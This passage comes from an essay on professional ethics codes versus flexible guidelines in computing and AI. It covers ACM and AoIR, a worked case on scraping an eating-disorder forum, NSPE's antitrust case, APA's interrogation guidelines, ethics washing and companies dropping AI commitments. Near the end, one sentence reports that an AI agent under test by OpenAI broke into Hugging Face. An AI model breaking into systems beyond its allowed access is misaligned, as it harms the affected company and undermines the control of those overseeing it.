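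Later writers disagree in similar ways. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) calls Munn's criticisms unfair to much of the work on principles, which tries to align a system's functions with ethical values. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025) accepts that early guidelines had little effect on software development, and describes a shift towards practical tools. Three years after Lundgren's reply, *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) still finds that frameworks rarely give operational detail on preparing data or monitoring a system in use. That suggests the field is maturing slowly, although stressing this gap also helps to justify the framework the paper proposes.

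Writers also disagree about what the overlap between guidelines means. Lundgren takes it as a sign of emerging consensus, but Stephen Downes (2025), who writes about education, thinks the familiar list of principles reflects a political agenda instead of an ethical one. Dron and George (2026), in *A matter of principle*, accept much of his argument but object to the meaning he gives the word "principle". Ladd would have expected this dispute, because he thought agreement among the drafters doesn't show that they are right.

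### Individuals and organisations

Lichtenberg's weakest answer is to Ladd's macro-ethical objection, though she does say that a code can state what a profession as a whole should aim at, as the ACM's does when it puts the public good first.

Her own argument, however, explains why enforcement tends to concentrate on individuals. Only requirements can lead to penalties, and a requirement should tell somebody specifically what to do. The medical association could define sexual misconduct in one sentence, but no one could define as briefly when a profession has spread the burdens of a technology unfairly. Such matters therefore tend to appear in a code as ideals, like ICLR's request to give priority to the less advantaged.

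The limits of codes that bind individuals matter more in AI than in many professions because companies make many of the decisions that people fear. Even if all of Google's researchers followed ACM's code, the company could still sign a military contract, and ACM's power to expel members doesn't extend to Google. Conference codes that cover sponsors or supporting institutions still penalise only authors, by rejecting their papers.

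Guidelines written for the whole field have a different weakness in that they often leave out who should act. If a guideline states only that "personal data must be protected", an engineer, her manager and the company's lawyers can each assume that the duty belongs to someone else. *Hidden Agents, Explicit Obligations* (2025), a linguistic analysis of AI guidelines, traces their failure partly to how their writers think about who is responsible. A related dataset, Griffin's *Agency in AI Ethics Guidelines* (2024), classifies 6,935 statements partly by how they treat the person or body that has to act.

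Ladd's stronger claim, that codes draw attention away from macro-ethical problems, has much less support. Testing it would require showing that a profession thinks harder about its effects on society when it has no code. Google staff opposed Project Maven even though the ACM had had a code for decades, so a code at least doesn't prevent such concern. The evidence fits the more modest conclusion that a code for individuals doesn't affect most of what organisations do.

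Some proposed remedies apply to the organisation itself. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) suggests that a company's principles would reduce risk more if the company published them and a board's interpretations of them were binding. Justin Biddle, in *How can we know if you are serious*, similarly argues that an ethics office with real power is more than a symbol. Rainer Mühlhoff's *Power Aware Ethics of AI Manifesto* (2025) calls on the field to study power structures, which is close to what Ladd wanted from professions in 1980. But a company can withdraw its own principles, as Google did with its weapons pledge in 2025, leaving the board with nothing to enforce. Only a law or a contract with an outside party can stop a company from changing the rules on its own.

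## The argument for flexible guidelines instead of codes

Ladd objected to professions voting on ethics. The Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR) also asks its members to approve its ethics guidelines, but the guidelines consist largely of questions that researchers answer for each study. AoIR chose this form over a code because its researchers study a changing internet, across countries with different laws and moral traditions.

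### How the AoIR guidelines work

The philosopher Charles Ess and AoIR's ethics committee published the first version, *Ethical Decision-Making and Internet Research*, in 2002. They warned readers not to treat it as a set of principles from which to deduce the correct answer. In their view, a problem is ethical because people can defend more than one response to it, so some disagreement will always remain.

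Annette Markham and Elizabeth Buchanan, who wrote the second version in 2012, preferred guidelines to a code of practice because guidelines let research stay flexible and adapt to new contexts and technologies. They build general advice from the problems researchers meet in their work. A 2002 rule about chat rooms would have been little help to someone studying a smartphone app ten years later, but in both cases a researcher can ask what people expect to happen to their words. Markham and Buchanan call the skill of answering such questions phronesis, Aristotle's term for practical judgement about particular cases.

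The guidelines are also pluralist, leaving room for several moral traditions. Ess and the committee contrasted an American tendency to weigh a study's risks against its benefits with a European tendency to protect participants' rights even when overriding them would be useful. A team with members in both places may have to satisfy both approaches. Pluralism has limits, however, as both early versions include the principle that the more vulnerable people are, the more a researcher must do to protect them.

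AoIR drew on its members to draft the third version of its guidelines. Its invitation to join the working group described a plan to collect comments by email and at its 2018 conference, revise the text, invite comments again and then hold a vote. This process doesn't fully answer Ladd's objection, since a vote can't show that the list contains the right questions. But members who accept the list still have to reason about each case, which is how Ladd thought ethics should work.

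### What changed between versions

The 2002 version takes what Ess later called a largely pragmatic approach. Researchers ask where a conversation takes place, what the site promises in its policies, and whether the writers are more like research subjects or authors. Someone in a support group may need anonymity, while a blogger may want credit.

The 2012 version pays more attention to context and to how researchers actually work. Markham and Buchanan asked researchers to consider whether data that looks impersonal, such as a table of locations, is connected to people, because all digital information involves individuals at some point. AoIR published a chart of questions alongside the guidelines.

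The third version, by Franzke, Bechmann and colleagues (2019), in *Internet Research*, keeps the earlier approach and adds two main elements. It pays closer attention to the stages of a study, from design through data collection, analysis and publication to the end of the project, when the team has to decide what to delete. It also addresses consent in studies too large for anyone to contact every person, where a team may be able to wait until publication and then ask the people it wants to quote. According to AoIR, the new version also extended the guidelines to protecting researchers, who may face harassment or spend months reading disturbing material.

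AoIR has not replaced the 2019 version, which is older than today's generative AI systems. At a workshop on the guidelines, Zimmer, Hård af Segerstad and colleagues (2024) named those systems and reduced access to data as new challenges. AoIR's August 2026 roundtable looked back at how AoIR had responded to new technology in each version, according to its announcement (AoIR, 2026).

Michael Zimmer, one of the ethics committee's chairs, has also begun to study whether researchers are ready to use such advice. He and Jessica Vitak surveyed 152 AoIR members and 73 members of the International Communication Association in late 2023 and early 2024. In *AoIR Ethics in Action*, Zimmer, Vitak and colleagues (2025) report possible gaps in preparedness and training, and plan to use the survey results in future updates. They also write that nobody had previously studied the ethical practices and preparedness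 of internet researchers. AoIR had therefore built guidelines from researchers' experience for two decades without measuring how many researchers consulted them.

### Guides to decisions

In *Codes of Ethics and the Moral Education of Engineers* (1983), Heinz Luegenbiehl proposed replacing engineering codes with guides to ethical decision-making that would help engineers reason through cases. He argued that practising engineers rarely use their codes, that clauses conflict without any method for resolving the conflict, and that compelling engineers to follow a code is hard to reconcile with their moral autonomy.

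Luegenbiehl accepts much of Ladd's argument about autonomy but rejects the conclusion that a profession has nothing useful to write down. A guide can pass on what experienced engineers have learned without requiring anyone to agree.

A guide can improve an engineer's judgement, but it does much less than a code to protect her when she acts on it. Davis wanted Robert Lund to be able to tell his boss that any other engineer would refuse too. Two engineers who reason carefully with the same guide may reach different answers, and the boss can then give the decision to the one who says yes.

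In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (2019), Jess Whittlestone and colleagues apply the problem of conflicting clauses to AI. They regard principles as a useful start, but think that lists of them obscure conflicts between them. For example, almost everyone supports both privacy and better public services, and people begin to disagree only when a service needs private data to improve. They call such conflicts tensions, and want researchers and policymakers to state each one openly, including what they would give up on each side and who would bear the loss.

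They expect this to bring principles closer to practice and to expose differences in values that a shared vocabulary can conceal. It may also show that people lack facts, or that a new technical method would reduce the conflict. Their argument is compatible with codes, since anyone who writes a rule about data has to decide how much privacy to give up, and for what. It implies that the people who write the rules should do this work first.

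### A worked case: posts from an eating-disorder forum

Suppose a university team wants to train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to spot posts by people in medical danger from an eating disorder. It finds a support forum that anyone can read without an account. About 3,000 people have written 40,000 posts there, and many of them stopped visiting years ago. The team plans to copy everything, remove the usernames and publish the classifier.

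Two clauses of the ACM code matter most. Clause 2.8, on access to other people's systems and data, states that public accessibility is "not sufficient grounds on its own to imply authorization". Clause 1.6, on privacy, states that personal information gathered for one purpose "should not be used for other purposes without the person's consent". ACM also asks professionals to collect no more than they need and to take precautions against re-identification.

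The team can answer several questions from these clauses. The fact that the posts are public doesn't justify using them without consent. Forum members wrote them to support one another, so the team should ask before using them as training data. It should also copy fewer than 40,000 posts if it doesn't need them all. Removing usernames isn't enough, because someone could paste a distinctive sentence into a search engine and find the original post.

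The clauses don't resolve the team's hardest problem, which is that it can't reach most of the people who left. The consent clause has no exception for research, so if the team reads it strictly, the project stops or shrinks to the posts of people who agree. But ACM also makes the public good paramount, and the team could argue that a tool that might save lives serves the public good. ACM provides no method for deciding how large the benefit must be.

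Using the AoIR guidelines, the team starts by asking who the forum's members are and what they expect. It reads the forum's rules, writes to its moderators, and learns that members can be as young as 13. Many of the writers are therefore both ill and young, so the team owes them more protection. At the collection stage, it asks whether it could recruit adults to donate their posts. When it plans the analysis, it arranges shorter shifts and support for the annotators, who will read thousands of accounts of self-starvation.

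The team uses a calculation to consider the questions about benefits and risks. Suppose 2% of posts come from people in danger, and the classifier catches 80% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 posts, it flags 160 of the 200 from people in danger and 490 of the other 9,800. Only 160 of its 650 flags, about one in four, are correct. The mistakes may do little harm if a moderator reads each flagged post and replies kindly, but they could do a lot if a platform automatically removes flagged posts or contacts parents.

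At publication, the team decides to paraphrase posts unless the writer agrees to be quoted. It also asks what others could do with the classifier. An insurer might use it to look for sick applicants, so the team offers it only to forums that agree to conditions. When the project ends, the team plans to delete the posts, but has to consider whether the classifier still holds traces of them.

This exercise has greatly improved the study, but the team still doesn't know whether to proceed without the consent of people it can't reach. One team might use only donated posts and accept a weaker classifier. Another might copy the adults' posts with the moderators' permission. Both could defend their choice under the AoIR guidelines, and Ess and the committee would say that such differences are normal. A forum member might reasonably ask why her privacy should depend on which team finds her posts.

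### Objections to relying on judgement

The team that answers the questions also wants the data. It has a grant and a deadline, and asking for consent would delay its work. These interests can influence the answer even if everyone on the team is honest. Lichtenberg's point about ordinary people applies here, since the harm seems slight, the victims are out of sight and it is easy to find a reason to go ahead. Whittlestone's method has the same weakness if the tension is stated only by people who gain from one side of it.

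Flexible advice also makes results hard to predict. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked whether there should be national ethical guidelines for research on data people generate online. Zimmer and colleagues identify five main tensions in the 50 responses, including one between consistency and flexibility. In the same collection, a group at the University of Gothenburg examines a proposed Swedish law that would move ethics review from national boards to individual institutions. The aim is less paperwork and more freedom, but the group warns that institutions may apply the law differently.

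Computer security offers evidence of what researchers do when they have guidelines but few firm rules. In a 2025 study, Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers that the leading security conferences published in 2024 and interviewed 24 researchers. The interviewees wanted to act ethically, but they differed in the values they considered, how they made decisions and what they concluded. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues summarise the interviews in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*. Researchers commonly relied on instinct, earlier papers and personal experience. They said they lacked formal guidance on what counts as ethical, and they had trouble working out whom a study might affect.

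This is awkward for supporters of guidelines, because *The Menlo Report* had offered security researchers advice on identifying the people a study affects since 2012. Either the interviewees didn't use it or it didn't meet their need. Supporters could reply that the researchers needed training, and Hantke and colleagues conclude from their own 20 interviews that a lack of ethics education is a major obstacle. But researchers would have to read a code too, so poor training counts against both codes and guidelines.

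The papers point to a problem with enforcement. Sri Ramulu and colleagues found that papers mostly reported approval by an ethics board, protection of human participants and responsible disclosure, which means warning the owner of a flawed system before publishing the flaw. Few discussed how the researchers had balanced harm against benefit, although *The Menlo Report* recommends this. A reviewer can check whether a board approved a study or when a company received a warning, but it is much harder to reject a paper because its authors thought too little about a question. Some researchers may have weighed harms carefully without writing about it, so the papers are better evidence of what researchers reported than of what they considered.

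Stricter requirements also have drawbacks. Several people whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed warned that too much regulation would encourage mere compliance, such as asking a language model to write the ethics section. They also complained that policies differ between conferences and change from year to year. Researchers may plan a study under one conference's rules and submit it under another's, so written requirements don't guarantee predictability either.

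### Do codes and guidelines differ in kind?

The forum case may make codes and guidelines look more different than they are. According to Laas, Davis and Hildt, a text binds a group's members by setting special standards for them, whatever its title. AoIR's principle about vulnerable people is a standard for internet researchers. ACM describes its code as "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems", which is nearly the same warning that Ess and the committee gave in 2002.

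One argument that codes and guidelines differ in kind is that a code creates a duty, while a guideline only gives advice. A team that copies the forum without consent has departed from the ACM code and owes its colleagues a justification, whereas a team that considers consent under the AoIR guidelines and decides against seeking it has used them as intended. This difference is real, but it depends more on the particular clause than on the whole document. The ACM code's "Avoid harm" leaves a computing professional with nearly as much discretion as an AoIR question does.

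The precision of a rule's wording is separate from what happens to people who ignore it. NeurIPS has a precise rule on the pay of crowdworkers, which can be crudely measured, and it has the power to refuse a paper. ACM can expel members for violating some very broad principles. AoIR's suggestion that researchers ask people before quoting them is fairly precise but carries no penalty. Most of the disagreement over codes and guidelines is about one or the other of these features, and drafters can choose them separately for each clause.

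### A few prohibitions and guided judgement

Since the choice can differ from clause to clause, a document can combine a few firm prohibitions with guidance on everything else. A hypothetical example shows where each fits. Suppose a harmful study does three times as much damage as losing a worthwhile one, and researchers left to their own judgement go ahead with 90% of the worthwhile studies and 40% of the harmful ones.

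Suppose researchers propose 100 studies that would quote support-forum posts word for word without asking the writers, and only 10 are worthwhile. A ban prevents all 10, for a loss of 10. Under free judgement, researchers abandon 1 worthwhile study and carry out 36 harmful ones. If each harmful study counts as three times as bad as losing a worthwhile one, the loss is 1 + 3 × 36 = 109, so the ban is far better.

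If 70 of 100 proposed studies that would analyse public posts without quoting them are worthwhile, a ban causes a loss of 70. Under free judgement, researchers abandon 7 worthwhile studies and carry out 12 of the 30 harmful ones. With each harmful study counted as three lost worthwhile ones, the loss is 7 + 3 × 12 = 43, so judgement is better than a ban here. Guidance can improve that judgement. If good questions and an outside reader halved the share of harmful studies that go ahead, the loss would fall to 25. The same improvement would cut the loss in the quotation case only to 55, still much worse than under the ban.

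Prohibitions therefore suit conduct that is nearly always wrong, especially if outsiders can easily see a breach. For the forum study, they might cover quoting members without permission and collecting posts after the moderators have refused. A rule against breaking a community's ban on undisclosed AI posts would have covered the 2025 Reddit experiment, in which researchers secretly tested AI-written arguments on users.

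For the remaining decisions, reviewers can require written answers to questions before the team collects any data. Hantke and colleagues describe a similar 2023 proposal by Reidsma and colleagues, whose self-assessment questions on disclosing security flaws could be adopted directly by ethics boards. NeurIPS also expects authors to obtain explicit consent or explain why they could not. Authors keep some discretion, but they have to justify their choice to someone who doesn't need the data.

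The result still depends on who writes the list of prohibitions. Researchers might agree to stop quoting forum members, because paraphrasing is easy. The members might want to ban any copying of their posts, which would hinder the research much more.

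## The charge that codes serve the people who write them

Critics of professional codes argue that people who write rules for themselves tend to write rules that suit them. Researchers, for example, would write different rules about copying forum posts than forum members would. A code can suit its authors in at least four ways. It can limit competition among them, raise the status of their occupation, ward off stricter rules, or move blame from an organisation onto individuals. Each charge needs its own evidence, because a code that does one of these things may do none of the others.

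### Limiting competition

Ladd thought that codes protect professions' monopolies, and the oldest support for this comes from medicine. In 1803 the English physician Thomas Percival published a code of medical ethics that American doctors later drew on. In *Medical Ethics and Professional Monopoly*, Berlant (1978) finds monopolistic rules in the code's treatment of trust, consultations, criticism and fees. Percival held, for example, that a wealthy physician should not treat rich patients for free, because this would injure his colleagues. Berlant also argues that English and American medical codes became more monopolistic over time.

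The rules on consultation and criticism are harder to judge. Percival began his code after staff at the Manchester Infirmary quarrelled during an epidemic, and patients do better when their doctors aren't fighting. But a doctor who may not criticise a colleague also can't warn that colleague's patients. The rule about free treatment is clearer evidence for the charge, since it is hard to see what any patient gains from it.

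Engineers wrote similar rules. In 1914 the American Society of Civil Engineers adopted a list of six prohibitions, which Luegenbiehl and Davis reprint. One forbade members from cutting their usual charges to underbid another engineer whose price they knew. None of the six mentions the public. In 1924 the American Association of Engineers put the public welfare above every other obligation, but the part of its code about duties to the public also listed charging inadequate fees and competing on price among the things an engineer should avoid.

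The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) adopted a stricter rule in 1964. Its members could not give a client any figure, even an estimate of working days, that would let the client compare engineers by price before choosing one. If the client insisted, the engineer had to withdraw. The US government sued in 1972, and the Supreme Court decided *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* in 1978.

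NSPE argued that the ban protected public safety. It takes more work to design an economical structure than a wasteful one, so NSPE expected engineers who competed on price to skimp on design, leaving the public with buildings that were more expensive and less safe. The court replied that the ban could protect quality in this way only if it kept fees up. Under the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, defendants can't justify a restriction by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The court called NSPE's attempt to do so "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the act.

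The ruling doesn't show that the engineers were insincere about safety. The trial judge made no finding on whether price competition leads to dangerous work, because he thought the ban was illegal either way. Congress had even told the government to choose its own engineers by a method much like NSPE's. But until 1968 NSPE allowed members to bid for foreign projects where local practice required it, even though unsafe engineering is as dangerous abroad as at home.

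Justice Blackmun, who agreed with the result, gave another reason to doubt the defence. The ban applied even when a client had given several engineers complete information about a project, so none would have to guess at a price. If three engineers would do the same job for $100,000, $80,000 and $60,000, a client who chose the first by reputation would have to break off negotiations to learn the second price, and break them off again to learn the third. A ban on deceptively low bids would have dealt with NSPE's stated worry without this burden on clients, and the courts left NSPE free to propose one.

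This suggests a test for other codes. If the authors chose a broad rule that also benefits them over a narrower one that would protect the public equally well, their interests probably influenced the choice.

### Raising status

In 1922 the engineer A. G. Christie wrote that the public knew doctors and lawyers had to follow rules of conduct but saw no such obligations on engineers, and so failed to recognise them as members of a profession. A code could help engineers win that recognition. The American Institute of Electrical Engineers had voted to write one in 1906 and adopted it in March 1912, after much debate.

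The electrical engineers' code made protecting a client's or employer's interests the engineer's "first professional obligation". Only four of its 22 sections dealt with the public, and they were mostly about communication. Engineers were to improve public understanding of engineering, discourage exaggerated claims, and discuss technical matters in engineering societies or the technical press rather than newspapers. An engineer who found a dangerous defect had to try to fix it and tell his client or employer, but he had no stated duty to warn the people in danger. Eight other sections dealt with the ownership of designs and data.

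Almost as soon as the early codes appeared, critics complained that the codes were too concerned with employers and fellow engineers. The 1912 code did put those interests first, but its text doesn't show why. Putting employers first made engineers attractive to hire, and keeping criticism out of newspapers protected their reputation. The code's writers may also have believed that loyalty to a client made an engineer trustworthy, as many lawyers believe of their own profession.

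The sociologist Andrew Abbott found a similar pattern when he compared the codes of many professions. The codes mostly address individuals and stress obligations to colleagues, and their enforcement depends on how visible an offence is. Scholars had explained such features by a code's usefulness to society or by the pursuit of monopoly, and Abbott added the pursuit of status, both within the profession and outside it. ICLR's action against invented references fits his point about visibility, since such references embarrass a field in public.

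### Warding off stricter rules

In 2005 the American Psychological Association (APA) had to decide what psychologists could do in military interrogations at Guantánamo Bay and other American detention centres. Journalists and the Red Cross had reported abuse there. An APA task force met for three days in June and produced 12 ethical guidelines, which the APA board adopted within a week under an emergency procedure.

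In November 2014 the APA board commissioned a law firm to conduct an outside review. The lawyers examined more than 50,000 documents and interviewed 148 people. In *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture*, Hoffman, Carter and colleagues (2015) concluded that APA's ethics director and other officials had colluded with the Defense Department to keep the guidelines loose.

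According to Hoffman and colleagues, the officials mainly wanted to please the department. It was one of the largest employers of psychologists and gave them many millions of dollars in grants and contracts. It was also deciding how far psychologists could take part in interrogations, and APA did not want them to lose the leading role to psychiatrists. The officials also wanted good publicity and growth for the profession. The investigators found many emails about influence and the media, but little discussion of which position was ethically right.

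The guidelines barred psychologists from any involvement in torture or in cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. But the US Justice Department had defined torture so narrowly that physical pain counted only if it was equivalent to the pain of a serious injury such as organ failure. APA officials knew that the word "torture" alone would therefore rule out little.

Some task force members from outside the Defense Department asked for definitions based on the Geneva Conventions, but the department's members and APA officials rejected them. An earlier draft would have prohibited techniques that intentionally caused psychological distress, although with a large loophole. A department official on the task force handwrote a replacement without that prohibition. For the next three years, APA officials worked secretly with the department to defeat resolutions in APA's council that would have kept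 psychologists out of these interrogations.

The pressure came from the press and from APA's own members, so this was not an attempt to avoid a law. But it shows how vague guidelines can keep out strict ones. A rule's precision alone doesn't show whom it serves, since the people who wrote NSPE's code gained from an exact prohibition and APA's officials gained from a vague one.

People named in the investigation dispute its findings. Morgan Banks, an Army psychologist whom the investigators describe as the ethics director's partner in the collusion, questioned whether the findings were too much a "prosecutor's argument to the grand jury", according to the Society for Military Psychology's *Hoffman Report*. He and four others sued for defamation. The claims of the three retired military psychologists among them were before the District of Columbia Court of Appeals in October 2023, according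 to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Banks v. Hoffman* (2023).

The investigators could not compel testimony. They found no evidence that APA officials knew of the "enhanced interrogation" programme, only that the officials had strong reasons to suspect abuse and avoided finding out more. Their account of how the wording changed is supported by drafts and emails, and is stronger than their account of motives, which they partly had to infer.

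### Moving blame onto individuals

The five plaintiffs also alleged that APA had used them as scapegoats, according to Psychotherapy Notes' *Lawsuit accuses APA of defamation over torture report*. They have a stake in the dispute, but their claim resembles a more general criticism of codes. Data & Society argues that focusing on individuals can help maintain institutional power by pushing responsibility and penalties from the organisation down to its members.

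The 1912 code is an early example. An engineer who found that his employer's business was "of questionable character" was supposed to leave as soon as practicable. The code placed no obligation on the business.

Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, find a similar problem in codes for data work. These codes concentrate on how individuals should treat data, so a person can follow them while working for a company whose business model violates people's rights. Their example is Cambridge Analytica, which targeted political advertising using data it bought from a researcher. The researcher had collected the data through a Facebook app from about 270,000 people, who believed it was for research. According to Taylor and Dencik, people at both organisations involved claimed they had done their own part with due regard for ethics and the law.

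There is less evidence that authors write codes this way to escape blame. A professional society can discipline its members but not their employers, so it has an innocent reason to address its code to individuals. But the effect on the public is much the same if nobody else writes rules for the employers.

### Who wrote the principles for AI

Many early AI principles came from organisations that build or promote AI. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 documents for *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019). Private companies had issued 19 of them and government agencies 18. More than a third came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and no African or South American country had issued one independently.

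In *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues analysed a larger collection of 200 documents and identified 17 recurring principles. Governments and companies were still the largest groups of authors, and about two thirds of the documents came from North America and Western Europe.

Critics call some of this work ethics washing, meaning the use of ethical language to look responsible or prevent regulation without changing conduct. Their argument against company principles is that public pressure for regulation builds, companies respond by publishing principles that they interpret themselves, lawmakers then feel less need to act, and the companies carry on as before. The publication of principles is evidence only for the second of these claims.

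Taylor and Dencik offer evidence about companies' intentions, drawn from observing technology firms and policy events and interviewing people in the field between 2014 and 2019. Some people saw discussion of ethics as a way to keep the digital economy running "without interruption from law and regulation". Others used it to limit damage to their reputation, and the bigger firms treated it as insurance against public alarm. Taylor and Dencik did not name all their sources, and everyone in their final set of interviews worked in Europe, so their work shows that these motives exist but not how common they are.

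They also report testimony from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI. He told the European Parliament that the group had worked for months on uses of AI that should be "non-negotiable red lines". Industry members then insisted that neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appear in the document. This is one participant's testimony, but it closely resembles what happened to the APA draft, where people with a stake in the outcome also removed the firmest wording.

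If the companies hoped that softer guidelines would prevent a law, the guidelines failed in Europe. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits several uses of AI. The guidelines may have delayed or weakened the law, but nobody can observe what lawmakers would have done without them.

In *Making sense of data ethics*, Hasselbalch (2019) describes European initiatives of this kind as spaces where interest groups negotiate what data ethics should mean. She argues that no definition is neutral, so outsiders should ask which interests took part rather than look for a disinterested group. The groups involved in European privacy law have changed. Privacy experts and national regulators developed the 1995 directive without business involvement, whereas consumer groups, civil liberties organisations and American companies all tried to influence the 2016 regulation that replaced it. Hasselbalch belonged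 to the same expert group as Metzinger and founded an organisation that promotes data ethics, so she has an interest in the field too.

Self-interest can also shape ethics work without anyone intending to deceive. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed people responsible for ethics at Silicon Valley companies. They found that these employees have to fit their work to company beliefs, such as that talented engineers can judge problems for themselves, that technology can solve them, and that the market decides what is possible. A concern that leads to a new testing tool fits these beliefs well, but one that leads to dropping a profitable product does not. In one way this problem is more troubling than ethics washing, because replacing cynical staff with sincere ones would not solve it.

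### Two companies that changed their commitments

The weapons pledge that Google withdrew in February 2025 was one item in a list of uses that its 2018 AI principles ruled out. The list also covered surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and Google removed all of it. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, explained the change in a blog post, citing global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should build AI that supports national security. The new principles refer to human oversight and widely accepted principles of international law, but do not rule out any category of product.

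In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the development of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

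Both companies appealed to what their rivals were doing, and the change gave both more freedom. Anthropic's argument has some force, because restraint by one developer achieves little if others take over the work, which is why Davis wanted an agreement among professionals. But each company had competitors when it made its promise, and the public most needs such promises to hold when competition is intense.

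A company that gives up a safeguard and blames its rivals may have only wanted to look responsible, or it may have sincerely overestimated how many others would follow. Its lobbying is better evidence of its motives than its explanation, since a company that gave up a safeguard only because rivals wouldn't match it should want a law that binds them too.

### Replies to the charge

One reply is that a code can serve both its writers and the public. When engineers build safe bridges, they gain status and the public is safer. NSPE's concern about deceptively low bids was reasonable, but the courts objected to the breadth of its rule. Self-interest is therefore a reason to examine a rule closely, but not enough to reject it.

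Some codes and commitments also work against the interests of the organizations that write them. Anthropic, for example, lost the Pentagon's business because of its limits on military use. In 1991 APA stopped accepting Defense Department advertisements because the department discriminated against gay and lesbian people. The decision disappointed many military psychologists, and APA reversed it in 2004, the year before the interrogation task force met. Such cases are good evidence that an organization is sincere about a rule while it keeps the rule.

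Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, makes a different reply in *From ethics washing to ethics bashing* (2020). She agrees that companies misuse ethics as a communication tool, but argues that critics who therefore dismiss ethics make a related mistake, because they also reduce it to what companies do with it. Moral philosophy is a way of examining reasons, including a company's reasons for regulating itself. Someone who objects that Google should not be free to rewrite its own rule on weapons is making an ethical argument, and could not make it if they rejected ethics altogether.

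Bietti's argument is a better defense of ethical reasoning than of any particular document. A critic can accept it and still think a company's published principles are worthless. To judge a document, it helps to know who drafted it, whom it binds, who can amend it and who enforces it.

### Three ways of drafting

*The Menlo Report*, the ACM's 2018 code and Google's AI principles give very different answers to these questions.

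| Text | Who drafted it | Whom it binds | Who can amend it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Menlo Report* (2012) | Computer scientists, lawyers and government officials | Nobody directly | The Department of Homeland Security, which archived it | Conferences that refer to it in their requirements |
| ACM code (2018) | An ACM task force, after public comment on drafts | ACM members | The ACM Council | ACM |
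| Google's AI principles (2018, revised 2025) | Google | Google | Google | Google |

Work on *The Menlo Report* began in 2009. Katie Shilton of the University of Maryland and Megan Finn of the University of Washington later interviewed the people involved. In TRAILS's *Navigating Controversy in Computing Research*, Shilton explains that the group included many lawyers but struggled to recruit ethicists and social scientists. The researchers in the group were writing advice for their own field, so they had an interest in keeping it workable. Advocates such as EPIC could comment on the draft but had no vote on it.

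When Shilton and Finn first spoke to the authors, most were pessimistic about the influence of *The Menlo Report*. They were more hopeful when the two later checked quotations with them, because conferences on security and network measurement had begun to cite the report and require ethics statements. Shilton attributes this change to the authors' standing in the field, since many served on conference committees. That standing made the group unrepresentative, but it also gave its advice influence. Even so, she told TRAILS that most computing researchers have still not heard of the report.

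The ACM invited a wider range of people to influence its code. A task force led by Don Gotterbarn, a specialist in computer ethics, published successive drafts and collected comments from members and the public before the ACM Council voted. The code binds ACM's own members, so it is plausibly a case of a profession restraining itself. But people outside the profession could only comment, and ACM alone decides whether a member has broken the code. Frankel, whose classification of codes Data & Society uses, recommended always involving outsiders in writing and revising a code, because professionals tend to focus on their duties at work and neglect wider obligations.

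Google holds all four roles for its own principles. It can consult outsiders, but they cannot block a change or demand a ruling when they think Google has broken a principle. This lets Google improve its rules quickly, but also makes them easy to remove.

Separating the roles can make a text last longer even when it is not binding. *The Menlo Report* still influences security conferences although its sponsor has archived it, whereas Google's weapons pledge ended when Google deleted it.

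## Whether a code can bind a field that needs no licence

In most countries programmers need neither a licence nor membership of a professional society, so a programmer expelled by ACM can keep working, whereas a doctor who loses her licence has to stop treating patients. This difference is part of a wider argument in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019). By then at least 84 initiatives had published principles for AI, and these had come to resemble the four principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Mittelstadt doubted that the principles would achieve as much in AI as in medicine, because medicine has four kinds of support that AI development lacks.

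### Medicine and AI compared

Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests before their own. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. When a company builds a tool to score insurance applicants, it answers mainly to its shareholders, the insurer wants to cut costs, and the applicants want cover. No developer on the project has a professional duty to put the applicants' interests first.

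This is still true in 2026, although two leading AI companies are public benefit corporations. Anthropic has been one since its founding, and OpenAI turned its business into one in October 2025. Directors of such a company must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue them for failing to do so, and the engineers gain no new duty to the people their models affect.

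Medicine also has a long record of what its members consider good practice. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, focused on professional conduct and a paternalistic duty to benefit patients. Later versions gave more weight to patients' own choices, and abuses such as the Nazi experiments and the Tuskegee study led to new rules. Mittelstadt found no comparable turning points in AI. AI developers come from many disciplines and often see less of the effects of their work than doctors do, so someone who helps train a model may never hear about the people it harms.

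AI developers have added little to this record since 2019. According to Wolf's *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics*, which covers ACM's work in the year to June 2024, the International Federation for Information Processing has adopted the ACM code. More societies now share a code, but it dates from 2018, and Wolf's committee was still exploring what role it should play in AI ethics. In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in may yet change the profession, but it is too early to tell, given that Congress took two years to respond to the Tuskegee study after it became public in 1972.

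Mittelstadt also argues that AI development lacks medicine's established methods for putting principles into practice. Doctors rarely reason from principles at the bedside, because hospital policies, ethics committees and earlier cases have already turned the principles into working rules. An AI team that accepts fairness as a principle still has to choose a norm for its field, such as lending, and then a requirement for its model. Agreement on fairness justifies neither choice, so the team has to defend each one separately. Methods for building values into design existed in 2019, but researchers had tried them mostly in universities. A team could use them to decide whom to consult, but not to judge whether the finished system was fair.

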